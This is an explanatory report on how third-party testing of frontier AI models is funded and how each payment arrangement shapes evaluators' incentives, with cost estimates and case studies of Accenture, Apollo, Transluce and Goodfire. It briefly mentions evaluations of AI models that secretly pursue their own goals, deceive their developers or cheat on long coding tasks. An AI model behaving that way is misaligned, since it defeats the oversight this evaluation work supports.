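# Who Pays for Testing Frontier AI Models, and What Each Way of Paying Encourages

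## Who tests frontier models and why the payer matters

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include any model or system that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of standard tests. A developer is the company that builds and trains such a model, so the term excludes firms that only build products on top of another company's model. An evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices.

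Models don't stay at the frontier for long. Developers keep updating and replacing them, so an evaluator that has tested one release usually hopes to test the next. The evaluator therefore rarely has only a single fee at stake with a developer.

A dangerous capability assessment tests whether a model can do serious harm, or help someone do it, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, a developer typically sets thresholds in advance, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and then tests whether the model crosses them. If it does, the developer has to add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before training the model further or releasing it, so an unwelcome result can be expensive.

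These tests leave a lot of room for judgement. A quiz about pathogens may measure skill at making weapons, or only general knowledge of microbiology. A hacking exercise may measure real offensive ability or a knack for puzzles. Small changes in a question's wording can shift a model's score. An evaluator that prefers a reassuring answer can get one without falsifying anything, by setting a test so hard that the model is bound to fail, stopping the probing early, or reading a borderline score generously.

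Developers' own teams do most of the testing. Outsiders check the internal team's work, try their own methods, or provide expertise and extra staff. Who pays matters most when outsiders check the developer's claims, because that work serves everyone else who relies on those claims, whereas providing extra staff is ordinary contract work for the developer.

Few people outside the developers test frontier models. Brundage and colleagues estimated that, at the end of 2025, specialised non-profits and government institutes together employed perhaps a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. The non-profits include METR, which has reviewed developers' own risk assessments, SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Transluce, which specialises in examining models' internal workings. Commercial firms such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs test models' safeguards by attacking them, and in 2026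 the consultancy Accenture entered the field through a partnership with the developer Anthropic. Among governments, Britain has the AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff, and the United States has the smaller Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members also include Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

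### Four questions inside "who pays"

"Who pays?" combines four questions: who provides the money, who chooses the evaluator, what the payment depends on, and who can end it. They are easy to confuse because one party often decides all four. At present, that party is usually the developer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public sees.

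The party that pays for an evaluation doesn't have to be the one that chooses the evaluator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside "skilled person". The firm always pays, but either the firm or the regulator may appoint the reviewer. A reviewer appointed by the regulator has much less reason to please the firm, even though the firm still pays. Kalkar and colleagues see the danger in letting developers shop around for evaluators, because evaluators then have a reason to be lenient to win repeat business.

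An evaluator can be paid for its time, for finished pieces of work, for each flaw it reports or according to its verdict. Kalkar and colleagues would tie payment to milestones, such as handing over a package of evidence that others can inspect. They would forbid making payment depend on a favourable result or paying extra for finding more failures. By contrast, a bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each qualifying flaw they report, so it deliberately rewards finding more failures.

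The power to end an arrangement is the easiest of the four to overlook, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of twelve African evaluation projects, treats it as central. The study counts a philanthropic grant as a resource that the evaluator controls for the funded period, because the donor cannot take it back at will. It gives only partial marks to credits for free use of a company's models or computers, because the company can withdraw them. The Ugandan group Sunbird AI ran its speech-recognition study on processors paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant. The African research community Masakhane ran one of its benchmarks on free credits from OpenAI, whose models were among those it tested. Both groups published independently, but OpenAI could have ended Masakhane's access during the work, while Sunbird would need a new grant only later.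 Neither project tested for dangerous capabilities, but the same difference applies to evaluators that do.

*Audit Cards* (2025), a proposed template for reporting on AI audits, also has separate entries for how the auditor was selected, for conflicts of interest, and for compensation and incentives.

The table lists the main sources of money, with the usual answers to two of the questions.

| Source of money | Usual form | Who usually chooses the evaluator | Who can end it |
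|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Fee, or in-kind support such as free model use | Developer | Developer |
| Donor | Grant | Donor | Donor, at renewal |
| Government | Appropriation (money a legislature votes for a public body for a set period) | Government, often its own institute | Legislature or ministry |
| All firms in the industry | Levy or regulatory fee, set by rule | Regulator, or the body that holds the money | Whoever can change the rule |
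| Insurer | Fee, recovered through premiums | Insurer | Insurer |
| Customer or government buyer | Fee, or part of the purchase price | Buyer | Buyer |

Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that evaluators outside government got most of their funding from donations and developer payments. They present levies, insurers and customers mainly as alternatives worth studying, and recommend none of them because the evidence is thin. The same sources can also pay for writing the tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests written by governments, by governments with contractors, by outside groups on grants, and by developers themselves.

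### What counts as financial independence

Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation broadly. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computing and other resources. Turning that definition into a rule about money is harder, and the field's documents do it by limiting evaluators' financial ties and by requiring evaluators to disclose them.

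Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit firm should avoid "material" revenue dependence on any single client, meaning revenue that could reasonably be seen as a threat to the auditor's independence. Other professions typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues hesitate to copy those numbers because there are so few frontier developers. A firm needs at least seven clients to keep each one at or below 15% of its fees, and at least ten to keep each at or below 10%. In comparing companies' safety policies, they name seven: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. An evaluator that did only frontier work would need all seven as clients, paying nearly equal fees, to meet even the 15% limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher threshold may be necessary, or that evaluators could take on other kinds of client.

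The main disclosure rule comes from *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1), a standard and checklist published on 4 December 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. The paper also cites it for the principle that payment should not depend on results. The two documents are not fully independent, because Conrad Stosz of Transluce is the first author of AEF-1 and a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. The Forum's 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, goes further for embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. It adds that developers should not own or govern these organisations and that the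 two should have no other significant business with each other.

An evaluator that earns 80% of its income from one developer would exceed any plausible limit on revenue from a single developer, but it could comply with a disclosure rule by publishing the figure. Disclosure leaves the financial tie in place and relies on readers to discount the findings accordingly.

Its coverage is also limited. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's twelve member organisations are closely tied to the AI industry through their donors and staff. In a sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and does not address the developer's power over future access. The complaint about access seems right, and it applies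 even when the developer pays no fee. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluators, similarly say that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to the next model.

### A simple model of the incentive

A small calculation shows how these rules bear on an evaluator's behaviour. Suppose an evaluator finds a fault in a developer's model and must decide whether to report it. Reporting lowers the chance that the developer renews the contract by an amount *d*, and the contract is worth *V*. Hiding the fault carries its own risk: with chance *q* somebody discovers what the evaluator did, and it then loses *L* in penalties, other clients and reputation. On average, reporting costs *d* × *V* and hiding costs *q* × *L*. Money favours honesty when

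*d* × *V* < *q* × *L*.

In an invented example, a renewed contract is worth $3 million to an evaluator, and reporting a fault cuts the chance of renewal by 30 percentage points. If the evaluator hides the fault, it has a 10% chance of being discovered, which would cost it $5 million. Reporting therefore costs $0.9 million on average and hiding costs $0.5 million, so the evaluator has a financial incentive to hide the fault. Discovery would cost it more than the whole contract is worth, but the incentive remains because discovery is unlikely.

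If a supervisor checks more of the evaluator's work and the chance of discovery doubles to 20%, hiding costs $1.0 million, which is more than reporting costs. The two costs are equal when the chance of discovery is 18%. Alternatively, a third party could assign evaluators to developers, so that the developer has no say in renewal. Then *d* is zero, reporting costs nothing, and even the original 10% chance of discovery is enough to favor honesty.

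Kalkar and colleagues propose measures of both kinds, though not in these terms. A supervisory body would check a random sample of evaluations, the most consequential ones, and any that attract credible complaints, which would raise *q*. Evaluators would redo unsupported work at their own expense and could lose their licence for serious or repeated failures, which would raise *L*. A separate body would assign the work, which would remove the developer's control over *d*. That body would also consider the results of past quality checks, so careful reporting could help an evaluator get its next job.

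By contrast, a ban on payment by results removes only part of the cost of reporting a fault. It rules out a bonus for a clean verdict, which would add its full amount to that cost, but the $0.9 million in the example remains because it comes entirely from the hope of renewal. Brundage and colleagues make this point about auditors in general.

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI evaluators, but there is reason to think *q* is low. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, that developers sometimes do not name them, and that models change soon after testing. An outsider who doubted a result would often have trouble repeating the test.

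The model measures lost revenue only in dollars, so a $3 million contract counts the same whether the evaluator earns $4 million a year or $400 million. The smaller organisation might not survive the loss, which is the argument for a limit on material revenue. Developers also welcome some findings, though the model assumes they dislike every one. British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Those testers did not depend on the developers for their budgets, so the example is weak evidence of what an evaluator paid by the developers would have done. It does suggest that *d* is small for a fault the developer can repair quietly and much larger for one that delays a launch or is reported in the press.

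The calculation also leaves out professional conscience and a sense of mission. Many people in this field took up the work because they worry about AI, and they may report a fault no matter what they stand to lose. Their honesty does not fully solve the problem, because a developer that is free to choose its tester can hire one whose sincere methods happen to produce milder results, without anyone hiding anything.

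Finally, some payers may want alarming results. A donor who fears an AI catastrophe might not renew funding for an evaluator that keeps finding nothing wrong, which gives the evaluator a reason to exaggerate problems. An evaluator that earns a bounty for each flaw also has a reason to inflate small ones.

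## What a dangerous capability assessment costs

The cost of an assessment limits who can pay for it. A university group can pay a few thousand dollars, but a few million usually has to come from a developer, a large donor or a government. Dangerous capability assessments span that range, from automated tests that finish overnight to studies in which participants work in a laboratory for a summer.

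Almost all dangerous capability assessments need skilled staff. Evaluators and developers hire from the same small pool of researchers, and developers' pay offers have risen steeply. The Decoder reports that METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour for human work when it recently compared the cost of human and AI work in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR counts a working month as 167 hours, so a full-time researcher at that rate would cost about $300,000 a year. That figure isn't anyone's actual salary, and developers probably pay their senior researchers a good deal more.

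### Tokens

Developers charge for use of their models by the token, a unit of text that a model reads or writes. Tests of a model's ability to hack or do research independently use far more tokens than a short quiz, because they run the model as an agent, which works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The best public cost figures come from benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) that measure general ability, but a dangerous capability test built the same way should cost about as much to run.

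Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each on average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) put the total at about $46,000 after the Leaderboard had added more runs, and found that testing one agent on a selection of the Leaderboard's benchmarks cost a median of about $800. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard one agent's results after paying for the runs, because test data had leaked into the agent.

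Longer tasks cost much more. *SpecBench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents cheat on long programming jobs, cost nearly as much as the Leaderboard for less than a tenth of the runs. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on long AI research tasks in June and July 2026, averaging $3.90 to $89.90 a task, depending on the model. In October, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 77 long tasks in areas such as software, science and engineering. One pass through the tasks cost about $285 with the cheapest model, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4, and $30,581 with the most capable, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

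| Benchmark | Published | Runs | Total cost | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | October 2025 | 21,730 | about $40,000 | $1.84 |
| SpecBench | May 2026 | 2,046 | $38,904 | $19 |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, all models | October 2026 | about 1,150 | about $56,000 | $48 |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-6 Astra only | October 2026 | 77 | $30,581 | $397 |

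The tasks in the table differ, so higher prices explain only part of the rise in cost. GPT-6 Astra used only 18% more tokens per task than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol but cost almost six times as much.

Cost also rises faster than the length of a run. At every step, an agent resends the record of its earlier work, so later steps cost more than earlier ones. If each step adds the same amount of text, a run that is twice as long uses about four times as many tokens. Li and colleagues found that the first hour of their three-hour runs took 18% of the spending, the second 31% and the third 51%. These estimates leave out the discounts that developers often give for repeated text, so the real increase is probably smaller.

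Li and colleagues stopped every run at three hours "for cost reasons". A one-hour limit would have missed 42% of all successes and moved Hunyuan hy4 from fourth place to ninth. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, would have lost only two of its 36 successes, though harder tasks would presumably take it longer. In a dangerous capability assessment, a limit chosen to save money could make a model look safer than it is, even if nobody intends that.

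Some funders now pay for computing separately. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists a $600,000 grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in July 2026 for its computing budget.

### Human comparison groups

A model's score often means little until someone measures how people do on the same tasks. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, depends entirely on such comparisons. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In a discussion under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the researchers behind the measure wrote that METR had spent over $150,000 on timing people, plus more on infrastructure and on bounties for new tasks. METR therefore made only as many tasks as it needed for an acceptable margin of error.

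The paper used 170 tasks. Only 32 were fully private, meaning that, as far as METR knew, nobody outside METR had seen or used them. Using only those 32 would make the margin of error about 2.3 times as wide (the square root of 170/32). By the same rule, halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks.

The post's author wrote a task that nobody completed under METR's supervision. METR estimated the task's length mainly from the hours reported by a tester whom the author had recruited. Because of how METR paid for this work, both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. The author says that both were honest. Leaving out all the estimated tasks barely changed the overall trend, so the incentive seems to have done little harm to the main result.

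Comparing models with people will cost more as models improve. Most of the tasks behind the original time horizon took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), and models can now do nearly all the tasks in an expanded set. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. At $150 an hour, one attempt at an eight-hour task costs $1,200, and one attempt at a month-long task costs about $25,000. If two people attempted each of 50 month-long tasks, it would cost about $2.5 million.

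A human baseline realistically needs at least two attempts per task. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of experts, had at least two people try each task and used the better attempt as the baseline. It recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University, and paid each of them for 4 to 16 hours of reading before the task began.

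Skilled people who will work without AI are also getting harder to find. In METR's follow-up study of how much AI speeds up software developers, some developers declined to take part, and others held back work that they expected AI to speed up. METR now considers that study design unreliable.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Finding out whether AI helps beginners do dangerous biology requires watching beginners try. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people from the Boston area who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. From June to August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to attempt five tasks.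 Together the tasks imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each came from.

Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, but the AI group got further through the individual steps. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

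The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to a METR (2026) post by a researcher who helped run it. Four people worked on it for more than a year.

Even this trial was too small. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%. Success turned out to be rarer, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a 90% chance would require almost 900 participants. At the same cost per participant, that would come to about $11 million, but METR says most of the costs are fixed, so the real figure would be lower.

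Benchmarks aren't always cheaper to create than laboratory trials. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. But a finished benchmark can test the next model for little more than the price of the tokens, whereas a trial needs people in a laboratory again. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. After OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, the Virology Capabilities Test could no longer show that models were too weak to be dangerous.

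The trial was also slow. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and the results appeared six months after the last session. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so METR's post proposes running such trials about twice a year as a check on the benchmarks. At the same price, that would cost $3.8 million a year. The post argues that skilled organisers are scarcer than money. Its author has an interest in seeing more trials, but the year of work by four people supports the point.

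The Frontier Model Forum, which is the developers' industry body, funded the trial together with the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, though Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. The team also registered its main outcome before the trial began and its analysis plan before learning who was in which group, which left little room to adjust the findings to suit a funder.

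### The European AI Office's tender

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, has put a public price on outside help with testing. Its 2025 tender was worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives the breakdown:

| Part of the tender | Value |
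|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | €2.0 million |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| Loss of control over AI | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Wider social risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| Software for testing agents | €1.08 million |

For these sums, the contractors for each of the five risks have to hold workshops, write private tests, adapt public ones, brief officials regularly and carry out complex evaluations on demand, according to the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*. The on-demand work can include "uplift studies", which, like the laboratory trial, measure how much a model helps people do something.

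A group led by the non-profit FAR.AI won the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear part. The group has two other members and three subcontractors, and the work lasts three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). If the contract is worth the full €1.8 million, the six organisations share about €600,000 a year, enough for roughly two full-time researchers at METR's assumed rate. One trial as large as the one in Boston would use most or all of the contract, so the Commission will probably get smaller studies unless it finds more money.

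SamuelK, who works for a firm that helps companies bid for EU contracts, complains that general consultancies usually win AI tenders because they know the paperwork, and advises organisations with fewer than 15 staff to bid only with a partner. Specialists won this tender, but there are few of them. SecureBio (2026), a member of the winning group, already had a contract for similar tests from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

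### A worked estimate

Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly pursue their own goals, says in *About Apollo* that it has agreed to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The price isn't public, but the cost of a team of the same size allows a rough estimate.

Six people working for four months is two person-years, which costs $600,000 at $300,000 per person-year, or about $150 an hour. A rate of $300 an hour, which may be closer to what a developer pays, would raise the cost to $1.2 million.

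Suppose the team also runs ten passes of a test set as large as Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, to cover different versions of the model and average out random variation. At GPT-6 Astra's list price, the ten passes cost about $306,000, which brings the total to $906,000. They would cost about $52,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol and less than $3,000 with Hunyuan hy4. If the developer provides the tokens for free, the evaluator's bill falls to $600,000, but the developer has in effect paid for a third of the assessment.

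The estimate leaves out security, which is hard to price because developers often supply it themselves. In the six-week pilot described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no fee. OpenAI pays for the computing, provides devices, infrastructure and temporary workspace, and screens the staff Transluce sends. The announcement does not include the cost of any of this. An evaluator that had to build its own secure facilities would pay considerably more than the estimate.

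One assessment is rarely enough. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its systems. The cost of repeating an assessment depends on how much of the work carries over. Suppose half the staff time in an assessment goes into building tests that last a year, and the other half into testing one model. The yearly cost is then $300,000 for building the tests, plus $606,000 for each model tested ($300,000 in staff time and $306,000 in tokens).

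| Models tested per year | Total at list price | Total with free tokens | Tokens as a share of the list-price total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.91 million | $0.60 million | 34% |
| 4 | $2.72 million | $1.50 million | 45% |
| 12 | $7.57 million | $3.90 million | 48% |

Testing more models lowers the average cost of an assessment but makes tokens a larger share of the total. An evaluator that tests many models therefore gains more from free tokens than one that tests a single model, and would find them harder to replace. METR spent $8.2 million in total in 2025, according to Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an entry in a database of non-profits. Testing 12 models a year at list price would have used nearly all of that. METR relies on what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers.

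Free tokens probably cost the developer less than they save the evaluator, because the list price normally includes a profit margin. Few recipients publish a value for such gifts. One exception is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its *Financial Transparency* values the access OpenAI gave the programme in March 2026 at $120,000.

### How costs shape what gets tested

These prices favour automated tests over trials with people. A few weeks before release, a developer can run an existing benchmark for a few hundred to a few tens of thousands of dollars. A laboratory trial would cost far more and finish too late. A donor with $2 million faces a similar choice between funding one trial and testing many models. Spending too little on human trials can give a developer false reassurance, but it can also lead the developer to pay for safeguards it doesn't yet need. In biology,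 for example, the cheap tests had suggested more danger than the trial found.

Some costs are falling. Connecting a single benchmark to a testing system could take someone a week before the Leaderboard's software cut the job to hours. Li and colleagues developed a standard procedure for turning working scientific and engineering programs into test tasks, and used it to produce 30 of their 31 new tasks. But token bills for the most capable models are rising. GPT-6 Astra cost almost six times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet raised the average score only from 0.67 to 0.69.

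An evaluator that has to test GPT-6 Astra can't switch to a cheaper model, and OpenAI sets the list price. A developer can therefore make independent testing more expensive by charging more for its best model, and can then decide which evaluators get free access.

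## Paid by the developer: Accenture at Anthropic and other contracts

Under developer-pays, a developer chooses and pays its own evaluator. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic said that staff from the consultancy Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company, the largest such arrangement announced so far. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will test models, attack them to find weaknesses, check safeguards, and assess alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended.

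Embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and question staff directly, which ordinary outside testers can't do. Anthropic also wants them to verify that it keeps its safety commitments. It chose Accenture partly because the consultancy knows how organisations use models in practice. Accenture gained that knowledge by helping businesses and governments use AI, the same line of business that ties it to Anthropic.

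### The money and Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) combines the two sums, but neither is a price for the evaluations. The money could be spent on hiring, training, software or secure offices.

Even so, the sums are very large for this field. A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, about 24 times what METR spent in 2025. At $300,000 per person-year, that would pay for more than 650 researchers, while the whole field outside the developers had perhaps a few hundred at the end of 2025.

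The billion that Accenture itself is spending also affects its incentives. A firm that builds large evaluation teams needs work for them, and only about seven companies train frontier models. The more Accenture spends in advance, the more it needs future contracts from those few companies.

Anthropic said in its announcement that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation." *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company would prefer pooled or government money and is paying Accenture directly because neither source exists yet. A pooled fund would hold money from several payers, and a separate body would choose and pay the evaluators. Britain and the United States spend public money on testing, but they spend it on their own institutes, so Anthropic is right that no established public source pays for embedded evaluators.

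The lack of a fund explains why Anthropic pays, but not why it also chooses the evaluator. Anthropic could have paid for an evaluator chosen by an outside panel, much as British financial firms pay for reviewers whom the regulator may appoint. A panel set up by Anthropic would be less independent than a regulator, but Anthropic would still have less control over the choice than if it picked the evaluator itself.

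### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture was already a large customer and business partner of Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, its family of models. Accenture also agreed to give tens of thousands of its developers access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Stanciuc describes this as the tool's largest deployment.

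Accenture also sells Claude-based services to its own clients. TechInformed reports that the business group includes engineers who build Claude into clients' systems. Accenture advertises a "ready-made bench of Claude experts" alongside Cyber.AI, a cybersecurity product it launched with Anthropic. So when Faculty judges whether Claude is safe, it is judging something its parent company sells.

Other interests pull Accenture the opposite way. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Anthropic deal. If it fell out with Anthropic, it could still offer clients models from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Anthropic has also set up a services company with investors that include Blackstone and Goldman Sachs. Fortune (2026) reports that the company undercuts traditional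 consultants because it both owns the model and installs it. Accenture is thus Anthropic's customer, reseller, evaluator and competitor.

The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on embedded evaluators on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. The letter doesn't forbid developers to pay evaluators, but it sets the condition that the evaluator and developer have no other significant business with each other. On any ordinary reading, Accenture fails that condition.

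Finding another firm of similar size without such ties could be hard. PwC, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, is rolling out Claude across its global business and training 30,000 of its American staff on it. Small specialist firms usually have fewer other dealings with a developer, but a single evaluation fee matters more to them.

### When the other business outweighs the fee

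In the simple model of an evaluator's incentives, the evaluator weighs the business it would lose by reporting a fault (*d* × *V*) against the expected cost of hiding it (*q* × *L*). For a firm like Accenture, *V* must include the other business the developer could take away. Reporting a fault can also reduce the firm's income even if the developer renews the contract, because a bad finding may put clients off buying services built on the model.

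Suppose, using invented numbers, that a consultancy has an evaluation contract worth $40 million and other business connected with the developer worth $400 million. Reporting a serious fault cuts its chance of keeping the evaluation contract by 30 percentage points, but its chance of keeping the other business by only 5 points, because the developer values that business too. The consultancy also loses 2% of the $400 million as clients lose confidence in the model. A specialist evaluator with the same contract has no other business to lose.

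| Cost of reporting the fault | Specialist | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation contract (30% of $40 million) | $12 million | $12 million |
| Other business (5% of $400 million) | none | $20 million |
| Clients put off the model (2% of $400 million) | none | $8 million |
| Total | $12 million | $40 million |
| Loss on discovery (*L*) needed to balance this if *q* is 10% | $120 million | $400 million |

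The other business matters more than the fee here, even though the developer is much less likely to end it. If a pooled fund chose and paid the evaluator, neither firm would lose the $12 million by reporting the fault. The specialist would then have no financial reason to hide it, but the consultancy would still lose $28 million by reporting it. Pooled or government money would therefore solve only part of the problem at Anthropic unless the evaluator also gave up its other business with the company.

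Accenture's size gives it more to lose from being caught in dishonesty. $400 million is less than 1% of its annual revenue of about $70 billion, and a scandal that drove away even a few large clients could cost more. The firm as a whole may therefore have good reason to be honest. But damage to its reputation would be spread across the firm, while the loss of the Anthropic account would fall mainly on the managers responsible for it. Much depends on whether those managers have any say over Faculty's reports or its staff's pay.

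Accenture also has some power over Anthropic that a small evaluator lacks. It is a very large customer, and Anthropic would risk losing its business by punishing Faculty for an unwelcome report.

A limit on the share of revenue from any one client would not help with a firm as large as Accenture. Anthropic could pay it $10 billion a year without exceeding a 15% limit. The Forum's ban on other significant business addresses the problem more directly.

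### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research used to operate under a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that lends a project its charitable status and handles its money. Apollo was still looking for money in December 2024, when its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024) said it had "room for funding". On 20 January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests.

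Apollo Research (2026) gave growth as the main reason for the change. Demand for its research and evaluations was rising quickly, and it expected to struggle to meet it as a non-profit. It argued that safety research and tools lag so far behind the risks that the response has to be much larger, which is easier for a company. It also expects AI safety to become a large market and intends to help shape it. A separate team would build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents.

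Selling software to other kinds of clients could make Apollo less dependent on any one developer. But if a frontier developer bought the software, Apollo would have the kind of side business that the Forum's letter warns against. The product also gives Apollo a reason to exaggerate, because reports of models deceiving their developers help sell software that monitors models for deception. Keeping the product team separate limits day-to-day influence on the evaluators, but both teams contribute to the same company's income.

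Apollo says it has new governance rules to keep it true to its mission. But *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), which announces a study of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, concludes that structures designed to balance profit against a public mission can't withstand financial pressure. Those companies face much more of that pressure than a small evaluator does, because they are raising vast sums and some are preparing to sell shares to the public. Even so, Apollo's legal form alone is weak evidence that it would turn down a profitable client.

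### OpenAI's November pilots

OpenAI signed agreements for embedded assessments with four evaluators in November 2026. One was METR, which doesn't charge developers for its evaluations. The others were Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings.

Transluce takes no fee for its pilot, only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access the embedded staff request. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

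Transluce still has something to lose, because it and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, and haven't settled the details. A harsh report in January could make OpenAI less generous when they negotiate those details. Transluce has promised to publish the access requests that OpenAI declined, which would make at least some kinds of retaliation visible.

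*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Apollo's pilot at length. They cover disclosure and don't mention a fee. OpenAI supplies the tools and computing. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms would offer useful protection whether or not OpenAI pays, because they limit what OpenAI can do with a finding it dislikes.

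Goodfire's pilot looks more like an ordinary service to a client. Its researchers will examine the internals of OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's staff improve them, though Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot resembles contract work for OpenAI, but reports no fee for it either.

Goodfire may have more money at stake in a possible sale of the company than in its fee. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that its owners want to stay independent or expect the company to become more valuable, but an interested buyer can come back. If a harsh report reduced the chance of a later $5 billion sale by one percentage point, it would cost the owners $50 million on average, probably far more than any fee for a pilot.

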